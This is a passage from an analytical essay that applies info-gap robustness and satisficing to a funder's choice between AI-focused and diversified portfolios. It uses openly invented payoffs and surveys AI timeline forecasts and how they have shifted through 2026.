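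Her argument is weaker on what makes an intervention robust, because ranking robustness is a property of a pair of options. Elmore says that calling for a pause works in a wide variety of scenarios because it doesn't depend on exactly how far AI has advanced since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Even if the campaign does the same amount of good whenever transformative AI arrives, its ranking can still change. The portfolio with one third of its budget in AI work is also worth the same amount, 4.67, whatever *p* is, yet the AI-heavy portfolio overtakes it as soon as *p* exceeds one third. Forecast errors can't push an option with a constant payoff below a target, but they can change its ranking because the other option's payoff still depends on the date.

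An intervention keeps its rank under every forecast only if it does at least as well as its rivals in every window. In the two-window example, AI work would have to yield at least 6 under late arrival, three times the assumed figure. Elmore may believe something like this about a pause, but she compares it mainly with other work on AI, not with malaria nets or moral philosophy.

The value of campaigning for a pause may also depend on when AI arrives. In the replies, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that an early push might spoil the chance of an agreement later, when AI is improving extremely fast and a pause would matter most. Elmore answers that a campaign gains influence with time, and that people need to know the idea before a frightening incident if they are to turn to it afterward. Another participant supports her with research on US presidents, which found that success in getting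 laws passed tends to bring them more success. That is limited evidence for a campaign that hasn't yet won a pause. If Elmore is right, though, years of early campaigning would still be valuable even with late AI, which would raise the late payoff of AI work. Raising that payoff from 2 to 4 extends the tolerable error in the median from 9.5 years to 23.5.

Even a small update can matter when a choice depends on a particular date. A commenter gives the example of choosing whether to specialise in influencing Republicans or Democrats, which depends on whether transformative AI arrives before the next US president takes office in January 2029. Moving the forecast by a year or two could reverse that choice. Forethought makes a similar point about reaching out to students and supporting candidates for junior political offices, which take years to have an effect. Both look more valuable if AI research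 becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 than by the end of 2027. Elmore concedes part of this, since she counts career planning among the better reasons to think about timelines.

A reader of Delaney's essay on timelines proposes separating robust actions from the others with a table that rates each intervention high, medium or low for each range of arrival dates. Rough ratings would be enough to find an intervention that beats another in every range, and choosing between those two would require no forecast. Where the order changes between ranges, the table needs numbers. For example, the AI-heavy portfolio beats the diversified one in two of the three windows, but calculating that the ranking can reverse when 0.23 of the probability is misplaced requires the sizes of its leads, which are 1.5, 2 and −1.

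## Choosing the performance target

The robustness comparison favours the diversified portfolio at targets between 3 and 4.67 and the AI-heavy one at higher targets. A funder can therefore make either portfolio come out ahead by changing the target, and info-gap theory provides no way to choose one. Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of the theory, argues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that it takes the "good enough" level as given, when choosing that level is the hard part. He argues that nobody can choose it sensibly without knowing how much robustness is lost by raising the target.

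A robustness curve does give that cost. But a funder who studies the curve before settling on a target may be tempted to choose the target that favours the portfolio they already like. The worked example makes this easier to avoid than it might be, because a funder who needs more than 3 only has to know which side of 4.67 the target is on. (All the payoffs here are still invented.)

### Satisficing and robust satisficing

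Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s as advice for people who can't compare every option. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Simon thought that someone with unlimited time and brainpower should maximise. Grantmakers satisfice in his sense when they review proposals as they arrive and fund those that clear a bar, which is reasonable because they can't see next year's proposals. That reason doesn't apply when a funder can already compare the two portfolios it is choosing between.

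The philosopher Michael Slote defended a more radical kind of satisficing, in which it could be rational to sell a house for a good price even if a higher one was available for no extra effort. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses whether a satisficing rule for long-term policy would have the same odd result. An earlier version (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) gives the example of a climate policy that keeps emissions and costs at satisfactory levels although another policy would cut both further in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the rule only as a necessary condition, so that a funder first finds the options that pass and then chooses among them on other grounds, such as ruling out options that are worse in every case.

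Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, make a stronger claim than Simon did. They think even someone with unlimited brainpower should often satisfice, because the missing information doesn't exist. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many important decisions involve uncertainty to which nobody can attach meaningful probabilities.
2. Maximising expected value requires such probabilities, so in these decisions it is unreliable and may be self-deceptive.
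3. The decision-maker can instead ask what result would be good enough, and which option would produce it under the widest range of conditions.
4. This is therefore the right standard for such decisions, and not just a shortcut.

Premise 1 is partly true of AI timelines. Schwartz and colleagues observe that an estimate that the New York Yankees have a 25% chance of winning the World Series may mean little from a ten-year-old but means more from a serious student of baseball statistics. A timeline forecaster has some evidence, such as trends in what AI can do, but no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to calculate a frequency. A forecast of 0.6 is therefore more reliable than the child's guess but much less reliable than a probability for a pair of dice.

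Premise 2 has a bigger problem, because the funder's target of 4.5 is an expected value, which can't be calculated without a probability. Sniedovich also stresses that an info-gap analysis can't start without an estimate. Doubts about the 0.6 are therefore a problem for robust satisficing as well as for maximising, although a maximiser acts on the estimate and a robust satisficer asks how wrong it can be before the target is missed.

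Premise 3 is easiest to accept when there is an independent reason for the threshold. Schwartz and colleagues give the examples of a person who wants $1 million at retirement and a business that wants a return that compares well with its competitors'. A second million would change the retiree's life less than the first, and a business that falls behind its rivals may lose its investors. Schwartz has also found that satisficers tend to be happier with their decisions, even when their results are worse. But a funder is spending for other people, and if one grant helps twice as many of them as another, it is hard to see why the less effective grant should count as good enough.

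### Why accept less than the best expected value?

The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate policy, recommends estimating the probabilities as well as one can and then maximising expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad think the main worry about this advice is that the policy that is best under one's best guess may be poor or even catastrophic under other probabilities the evidence allows. The worry is milder in the worked example, where the worst the AI-heavy portfolio can do is 3, compared with 4 for the diversified one.

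A maximiser can also take doubts about the forecast into account. Suppose a funder thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The AI-heavy portfolio is worth 4.5 if *p* is 0.3 and 7.5 if *p* is 0.9, an average of 6.0. The diversified portfolio is worth 4.6 and 5.8, an average of 5.2. A funder who is sure that *p* is 0.6 would calculate the same values, because each portfolio's value is linear in *p* and its average therefore depends only on the average of *p*. So a funder who chooses the diversified portfolio because the forecast is uncertain gives up 0.8 on average, and needs to explain what they gain in return.

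A funder whose values have no threshold might still justify a performance target by pointing to thresholds in the world. A small research field, for example, might stop working altogether if its budget fell below some level, because the experts would leave. That is a good reason to keep the field above that level, but the collapse belongs in the payoff table, and an expected value calculation would then include it too.

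Robustness sometimes requires giving up very little expected value. Schwartz and colleagues borrow the "principle of the flat maximum", which holds that under uncertainty many good options are practically equivalent. A student choosing among several excellent colleges, for example, can't know which will turn out best, but the colleges may differ a lot in how well the student would fare if things went wrong. The example with square-root diminishing returns also has a flat maximum. At the nominal forecast, the best mix has 78% in AI work and is worth 7.69, while a mix with 64% in AI work is worth 7.60, only about 1% less. If early arrival turned out to be impossible, the 64% mix would be worth 5.20 and the 78% mix 4.58. Most people would probably accept a 1% loss for that protection. With constant returns, the diversified portfolio has 13% less expected value than the AI-heavy one, which is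 much harder to defend.

Engineers build bridges to hold far more than the calculated load, partly to protect against faults that nobody thought of. Similarly, an allocation that does acceptably in every case the funder has listed might also do better in the cases missing from the list. Mogensen and Thorstad mention an argument like this but aren't sure whether to endorse it. They also point out that long-term policies take so long to produce results that nobody has a track record showing that robust satisficing works better than its rivals. The case for it therefore depends mostly on whether its principles are convincing.

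It is possible to seek robustness without satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad describe Martin Starr's domain criterion, which needs no performance target and picks the option that does best under the largest share of all possible sets of probabilities. In the worked example it picks the AI-heavy portfolio, which is ahead whenever *p* is above one third, or two-thirds of the range from 0 to 1.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing against the domain criterion by comparing both to elections in which each possible set of probabilities has a vote. Under the domain criterion, each voter names only a favourite. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If someone splits the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, its supporters may divide 30–30, and the tax alone then wins. Under robust satisficing, voters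 approve every option that meets the target, so most supporters of one version would also approve the other, and the split does no harm. This matters for funders because almost any grant programme can be divided into several versions. However, Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting methods without an approval threshold might be better than both, and they regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying a rule that combines robustness with satisficing.

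### Do probabilities come back in?

Schwartz and colleagues say we can call one college more robust than another without claiming anything about how likely things are to go wrong, although critics suspect that rules like this rely on unstated probabilities. For a student of field biology, Brown is a more robust choice than Swarthmore if Brown could lose more of its biologists and still be acceptable, and anyone can establish that by counting biologists. Similarly, a planner can take one centimetre of sea-level rise per decade as the best estimate and ask how large an error a policy can absorb, without saying how likely any error is.

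This reply works for the calculation but runs into trouble when someone uses the result. Mogensen and Thorstad write about Robust Decision Making, a related method from RAND that looks for policies that do acceptably across many plausible futures. To say that one policy does so in more futures than another, an analyst needs a way to measure how many futures there are, and such a measure looks a lot like a probability. If it is a probability over possible values of *p*, the statistician Leonard Savage's objection applies. The funder can average those values, as in the example with 0.3 and 0.9, and return to a single *p* and ordinary expected value.

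Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, though they don't know how persuasive people will find it. Some philosophers think that weak evidence justifies only a range of probabilities, with no single correct value in it. If so, measuring the size of the range would not amount to assigning probabilities, since none of its members will turn out to be right.

Info-gap analysis measures distance from the nominal forecast instead of counting cases, so it avoids part of the charge. But a funder who prefers a robustness of 0.35 to one of 0.30 must still think that errors between those sizes are worth guarding against. Denying that any value of *p* is correct also fits info-gap language badly, because a forecast of 0.6 then can't be wrong by 0.30. The funder would have to read robustness as the range of people's forecasts under which a portfolio meets the target, as with the trustees who hold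 different forecasts but can vote for the same grants. That reading seems usable, and arguably clearer.

### Where a target could come from

Large funders already use cost-effectiveness bars. GiveWell states its bar as a multiple of the good done by giving cash directly to very poor people, and has used bars of about eight and about ten times cash at different times. Suppose cash yields 0.5 per unit of budget on the scale of the worked example (another invented figure). Eight times cash is then a target of 4.0, which the diversified portfolio meets whatever *p* is. Ten times cash is a target of 5.0, at which the AI-heavy portfolio tolerates twice as much error as the diversified one, so a seemingly routine change in the bar would reverse the choice.

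Funders also usually apply a bar to each grant, while the targets so far have applied to a whole portfolio. One of Ben-Haim's methods for a decision with several requirements is to use the robustness of the least robust one. At a bar of 3, AI work passes if *p* is at least 0.125 and long-horizon work passes if *p* is at most 0.75. If both must pass, the funder can therefore tolerate an error of only 0.15, in the direction of AI arriving sooner. At a bar of 4.5, long-horizon work fails even if the forecast is right, since it is worth only 3.6, so the funder would drop it. Applying a bar to each grant can thus rule out the diversified portfolio at a target where the portfolio as a whole is the more robust choice.

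A funder could instead set the target as a share of the best nominal result. The better of the two portfolios is worth 6.0 at the nominal forecast, so a funder who wants at least 75% of that has a target of 4.5 and should choose the diversified portfolio. If the funder could also put everything into AI work, which is worth 6.8, the same 75% becomes 5.1, and the AI-heavy portfolio is now more robust than the diversified one, 0.18 to 0.05, although neither portfolio has changed. For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold to defining "satisfactory" by regret, meaning how far an option falls short of the best one available, as users of Robust Decision Making usually do. Defenders of regret reply that people want to avoid choices that will look foolish next to the alternatives. That is a real concern for a foundation with trustees, but it is a poor reason to let the other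 available options determine how two portfolios rank.

The most natural target for an investor is the return on a safe alternative. In the worked example, that is the 4.67 from the one-third mix, which is also where the robustness curves cross. A funder who will accept this return should take the safe mix, while one who insists on even slightly more should put everything into AI work. The target isn't much help when such a small increase changes the allocation so much, although with diminishing returns the change would be gradual.

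None of these targets is clearly right. The case is strongest for the cost-effectiveness bar, because it reflects what the money could do elsewhere and the funder can set it before looking at either portfolio. Its accuracy depends on how well those other uses are estimated.

### Expected and realised results

All these targets are for expected value, but a funder might care about what the portfolio actually achieves. The AI-heavy portfolio has an expected value of 6.0, but it will actually yield 8 if transformative AI arrives early and 3 if it arrives late. If the realised result must be at least 4, the AI-heavy portfolio fails when AI arrives late, while the diversified portfolio, which yields 6 or 4, passes whether AI arrives early or late. The table shows when each portfolio meets a realised target.

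| Realised result required | AI-heavy | Diversified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | Always | Always |
| Above 3, up to 4 | Only if arrival is early | Always |
| Above 4, up to 6 | Only if arrival is early | Only if arrival is early |
| Above 6, up to 8 | Only if arrival is early | Never |

A portfolio's robustness can depend heavily on whether the target is for the expected or the realised result. The AI-heavy portfolio still meets an expected target of 4 when the forecast is too high by up to 0.40. But its chance of a realised result of at least 4 is *p*, so its robustness is 0.10 if the funder wants that chance to be at least 50%. If the funder wants a 90% chance, the portfolio fails even at the nominal forecast. The diversified portfolio's small advantage at an expected target of 4.5 disappears when the target is for the realised result, because both portfolios then succeed only if arrival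 is early.

Which kind of target makes sense depends on who is choosing. A retiree has only one retirement, so it is reasonable for them to care about the realised result. A foundation is one funder among many, and if others are paying for long-horizon work, a bad result for the foundation when AI arrives late needn't be bad for the world. Trustees may still worry about being judged afterward. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) notes how natural it is to judge decisions by their results, as when a company rates a hiring decision by how well the new employee performs. But if 0.6 was a fair forecast, a result of 3 had a 40% chance of happening, and getting it wouldn't show that the choice was a mistake.

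The aim of avoiding catastrophe supports a realised target with a fixed threshold, but it doesn't support the diversified portfolio. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that a catastrophe is bad by a fixed standard, so a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if people discovered that it had become unavoidable. But the payoffs here measure how much good the budget does, not how well the world goes, and a result of 3 means only that the money did less good than it might have. If the funder fears a catastrophe caused by early AI, the result for early arrival matters most, and there the AI-heavy portfolio yields 8 and the diversified one 6.

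Mogensen and Thorstad find the suspicion of hidden probabilities harder to evade when a rule counts possible futures than when it counts possible probabilities. Transformative AI will either arrive on one particular date or never arrive, whereas a philosopher can deny that *p* has a correct value.

### Opportuneness

Performance targets deal only with errors that hurt. Opportuneness, the smallest error that makes a windfall possible, uses a second and higher target, *r_w*:

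β̂(*q*, *r_w*) = min { *h* : [ max *R*(*q*, *u*) over all *u* in *U*(*h*) ] ≥ *r_w* }

This is the robustness formula with the best case in place of the worst and the smallest *h* in place of the largest.

Suppose the funder counts an expected value of 6.5 as a windfall. The AI-heavy portfolio's best case within *h* of the forecast is 6 + 5*h*, so it can reach 6.5 only if the forecast is off by at least 0.1, which puts the true probability of early arrival at 0.7 or higher. The diversified portfolio can never reach 6.5, since it is worth only 6 even when early arrival is certain. Ben-Haim defines the opportuneness as infinite in such cases. With constant returns, only mixes with more than 56% in AI work can reach this windfall.

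Ben-Haim calls robustness and opportuneness sympathetic when a change in the decision improves both, and antagonistic when it improves one at the expense of the other. For the funder, they are sympathetic when the target is above 4.67, because moving money into AI work then makes the portfolio both more robust and more opportune. Below 4.67 they are antagonistic. At a target of 4.0, for example, cutting AI work from 75% of the budget to 60% raises the robustness from 0.40 to about 0.48, but it also raises the favourable error needed for a windfall of 6.5 from 0.10 to about 0.31.

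At a target of 4.5, the two portfolios are almost equally robust. A funder who breaks ties by opportuneness would choose the AI-heavy one, unless the diversified portfolio's extra 0.05 of robustness covers errors the funder has particular reason to expect.

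## How large the errors in AI timeline forecasts have been

In the worked example, the AI-heavy portfolio stays ahead if the forecast of 0.6 is too high by no more than 0.27, or if its median date is too early by no more than 9.5 years. Whether that margin is large depends on how wrong AI forecasts tend to be. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so we can't yet measure the error in its forecast arrival dates. The only errors on record are for smaller milestones such as benchmark scores, though we can also measure how far forecasters disagree and how often they change their minds.

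### Forecasts in late 2026

The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

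*When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a question on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers. In July 2026, the median forecast from its roughly 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. Among other requirements, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, according to Manifold's prediction market of the same name, which copies the question's rules.

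Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expect a much longer wait, with a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median for superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, was 2047. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

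The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

The table converts these medians, and Toby Ord's own, into *p*, the probability of arrival within ten years. The conversion uses the same chance of arrival every year and counts from October 2026.

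| | What has to happen | Median | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | About the end of 2027 | At least 0.35 |
| Metaculus | One system passes a set of tests | October 2032 | 0.69 |
| Ord, for Forethought | AI could take over if misaligned, and doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 0.46 |
| AI researchers, from Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 0.37 |
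| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 0.26 |

The first row does not use the formula. A 35% chance before 2028 means at least a 35% chance within ten years, so even the low end of the AI Futures range is above the break-even probability of one third.

The break-even value lies between the Metaculus forecast and the expert panel's. The two forecasts differ by 0.43, more than the 0.27 error at which the ranking still holds, so the choice of forecast can change which portfolio ranks higher.

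Both conversions are probably a little too high. In October 2025 the median on Metaculus was June 2033, and forecasters gave a 75% chance of arrival by June 2045. A constant yearly chance with the same median would reach 75% in early 2041, so the forecasters' distribution has a fatter tail than the formula allows. The panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, so its probability for the next ten years must be below 0.25. The experts gave that figure on the assumption that AGI would arrive before 2100, and their median probability of that was 80%. Multiplying the two gives an unconditional *p* of at most about 0.20, though multiplying medians is only a rough guide to what individual experts believe.

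The forecasts also concern different events. A system could pass the Metaculus tests before it changed civilisation much, which would make 0.69 too high for transformative AI. AI could also double the pace of technological progress before it matched professionals in every office job, which would make the panel's figure too low. The two groups would probably disagree less if they used the same definition.

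The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of forecaster. In an earlier survey, the forecast dates for machines outperforming people at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. Portfolio notes that the gap was still 56 years in the newest survey, where the median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. Converted to *p* in the same way, counting from the survey date, the answer about tasks gives 0.32 and the answer about occupations gives 0.09. The two events sound almost the same, and the survey could not explain why the answers are so far apart.

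The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most members would agree that AGI exists, so respondents had to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. Readers found an error in how the institute's *Introducing LEAP* described answers to a question of this type, and the institute revised the text.

Forecasts are uncertain both because experts disagree and because each expert is unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each of these accounts for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions. A funder who looks only at the spread of the experts' medians would therefore miss about half of the variation.

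Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that when the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22% thought AGI already existed and 4% thought it impossible. The sample is small, but it suggests that even after AGI arrives, people could argue for years about whether a forecast has come true.

### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Impacts surveys offer the longest series. Each *p* below is for the ten years after the survey.

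| Survey | Median date | Years away | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 0.14 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 0.17 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 0.25 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 0.32 |

The median forecast moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, or 13 years by Sarma and colleagues' figures. This raised *p* by only 0.08, even though the shift was larger than the 9.5 years that would reverse the ranking. The 9.5-year tolerance applies to a median 7.6 years away, and a revision of that size changes *p* much less when the date is decades off.

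Some of the change may be due to a different mix of respondents. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked almost the same questions as the earlier surveys, but the sample grew from about 700 researchers from two publication venues to 2,778 from six. The latest survey had a 10% response rate, and its authors think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Respondents gave only a few dates and probabilities each, so analysts have to fit a curve to each set of answers and decide how to combine the curves, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out.

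In 2025 the Metaculus median moved the other way, from April 2030 in February to July 2032 in August (according to Metaculus) and June 2033 in October. Over those eight months *p* fell from 0.74 to 0.60, about half the fall needed to reverse the ranking. The October median happens to match the worked example's nominal forecast. By March 2026 the median had come forward again, to September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki.

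The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, experts raised their average by 0.20 of a level and superforecasters by 0.39. About three quarters of these repeat respondents stayed within one level of their first answer.

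The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more sharply. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for the start of an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* was published, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely year. Some newspapers later exaggerated how much his median had moved by measuring from the scenario's year instead of his previous median. The team tried to correct them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*.

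*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) slightly shortened the forecasts and clarified that they assume the fastest technically feasible progress. At the time, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His co-author Eli Lifland thought 2030 had been about right for a superhuman coder, an easier milestone. By 10 November, both expected the superhuman researcher in 2027.

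Most of that change came from one report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast. In the most aggressive version of their model three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

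Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and outsiders can't tell which. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. A funder who rebuilt a budget around this revision would be relying on data that almost nobody has seen.

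The revision also hardly changes *p* in the worked example, because 2027 and 2029 are both well within ten years for the arrival of a superhuman researcher. The same applies to the revisions by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that his estimate moved from five to ten years away in December 2025, to about 2030 in May 2026, to 2028 or 2029 in the autumn. His colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, according to Inc. Russia. These are large changes for someone choosing a career, but a funder who already expected AI within ten years has less reason to react.

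### Forecasts checked against results

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares his own predictions and those of several groups with 18 months of results. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most predictions, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts also underestimated progress.

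The Forecasting Research Institute found the same with its own panel. In spring 2026 it asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from AI's level of 1.5 hours at the time. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% in a forecasting tournament that the institute began in 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

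The largest miss was on research mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet validated the result. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI published a computer-checkable proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof passed the main independent technical checks.

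These errors favour the AI-heavy portfolio, because an arrival sooner than forecast only increases its lead. The funder in the example should worry about forecasts that were too fast, and there are fewer of those. Todd considers the leaders of AI companies slightly too optimistic, and *AI 2027* was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. The August update gave a range of 70 to 90%.

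In the worked example, the ranking reverses only if the median wait grows from 7.6 years to 17.1, which would happen if progress ran at 44% of the expected pace. At 65% of the pace, the wait would be 11.7 years and *p* would be 0.45, so the AI-heavy portfolio would still be ahead. An error as large as that of *AI 2027* would use up a little more than half of the tolerance of 0.27.

This is encouraging for the AI-heavy portfolio, but milestones are an imperfect guide to the arrival date. Forecasters may expect progress too late on exam-like tests and too early on real-world work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI, that systems complete much shorter tasks in practice than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large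 effect on economic output or jobs by now. Transformative AI is defined by such effects, so it could still arrive later than forecast despite a string of surprisingly early results on maths problems.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Given this disagreement, Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that people should plan for the whole range of credible dates instead of deciding which camp is right. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. Even Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was spread widely, with a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Under that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

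Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A government minister might use it to justify believing whichever credible date is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A minister might also wait until the date becomes clear, but by then there would be time only for hurried, blunt responses.

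He recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival, because they are least prepared for it. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may have the opposite problem of betting on early arrival instead of hedging against it. If AI arrives in 2035, different people will probably be in power, different companies may lead the field, and China may make better chips, so plans built around today's politics would be of little use. He also thinks people undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or an organisation. Giving What We Can, which he helped start in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, now has more than 10,000 members. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after they took AI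 timelines into account.

Ord's argument is mainly about the mix of projects within AI work, so it doesn't directly support spending on other causes, but it does support budgeting for something that would be useful if AI arrives late.

A commenter on the essay accepts that timelines should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on short ones. The commenter gives about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. Another reason is that the commenter thinks people have more leverage if AI arrives early, partly because the world will have changed less and the risk is greater. The most important claim for a funder is that work aimed at short timelines is also useful if timelines are long, and usually does little harm in that case, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon.

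Another reader doubts that the harm would be small. Companies justify building more powerful AI by saying that it is coming soon anyway and that they should be at the front to make it safe. The commenter replied that the advice wasn't meant for people at those companies. That is fair, but funders who expect short timelines could still be persuaded to support those companies.

If the commenter is right, the late payoff of AI work in the worked example should be higher than 2. At the payoff of 4 considered earlier, the break-even probability is 0.20, about the same as the expert panel's unconditional forecast. The commenter gives no measurement of how much AI work carries over, and neither does Ord for the projects he thinks people undervalue.

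## How far the answer depends on the starting forecast

The robustness figures for the two portfolios have all started from a forecast of 0.6. Published forecasts put *p* anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.69, so a funder could reasonably have started somewhere else. Moshe Sniedovich thinks this dependence is fatal to info-gap theory. An info-gap analyst measures robustness outward from an estimate, but is supposed to use the method only when estimates are poor. If the estimate is far from the truth, he argues, a measurement taken from it is worthless. In *A Short Second Opinion on Info-Gap Decision Theory* he sums up the theory as an arrow leading from a "wild guess" to a "robust decision", which breaks the rule of garbage in, garbage out. (He also objects that the analysis ignores values far from the estimate, which is a separate complaint.)

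Sniedovich thinks even the notation hides how much robustness depends on the estimate. Ben-Haim writes robustness as a function of the decision and the target, ĥ(*q*, *r*). Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* replaces the target with the estimate to emphasise this dependence.

The philosopher Jan Sprenger makes a milder version of the objection, which Sniedovich discusses in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory, Review # 27* (2011). Sprenger asks what justifies starting from a single estimate when the model behind it may be highly biased, since this favours that model over rivals that may be just as good. A funder who starts from Metaculus instead of an expert panel likewise favours one forecast over another that may be just as good.

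How much damage this does depends on what the funder is comparing.

### The same payoffs, opposite rankings

With the same invented payoffs as before, the AI-heavy portfolio leads the diversified one by 3*p* − 1. A funder who starts from the Metaculus forecast of 0.69 values the AI-heavy portfolio at 6.45 and the diversified one at 5.38. The AI-heavy portfolio stays ahead unless the forecast is too high by more than 0.36. A funder who starts from the expert panel's 0.26 values them at 4.30 and 4.52, and the diversified portfolio stays ahead unless the forecast is too low by more than 0.07. The two funders will make different grants even though they used the same method and payoffs.

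Their calculations don't contradict each other, though. Both funders found that the ranking reverses when *p* is one third, and each tolerance is the distance from that funder's starting forecast to one third. However bad the forecast is, the AI-heavy portfolio is better whenever *p* is above one third. The analysis can't determine whether the right value is above or below one third, because that judgment comes from the forecast.

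A large tolerance isn't evidence of a good forecast. Extreme forecasts produce the largest tolerances because they are furthest from the break-even probability. Someone who announced a *p* of 0.95 after reading a single blog post would give the AI-heavy portfolio a ranking robustness of 0.62, compared with 0.36 from about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus. A tolerance becomes informative only when the funder compares it with a separate estimate of how wrong such forecasts can be. For example, the gap of 0.43 between Metaculus and the expert panel suggests that an error of more than 0.36 is plausible.

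### Portfolios that fail in the same direction

The starting forecast matters much less when the funder has a target and both portfolios miss it for the same reason. At a target of 4.5, both fail when early arrival is too unlikely. The AI-heavy portfolio needs a *p* of at least 0.30 and the diversified one needs at least 0.25, so the AI-heavy portfolio is not the more robust of the two at any forecast. If the forecast is above 0.30, the diversified portfolio is more robust by exactly 0.05. If it is between 0.25 and 0.30, the AI-heavy portfolio misses the target even if the forecast is right, while the diversified one has a little robustness left. Below 0.25, neither has any.

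The diversified portfolio therefore succeeds whenever the AI-heavy one does, so the forecast doesn't change their order. It does change the size of the diversified portfolio's advantage, which is the chance that the right value lies between 0.25 and 0.30. Someone confident that *p* is close to 0.69 would put that chance near zero, but someone who trusts the expert panel might think it quite high.

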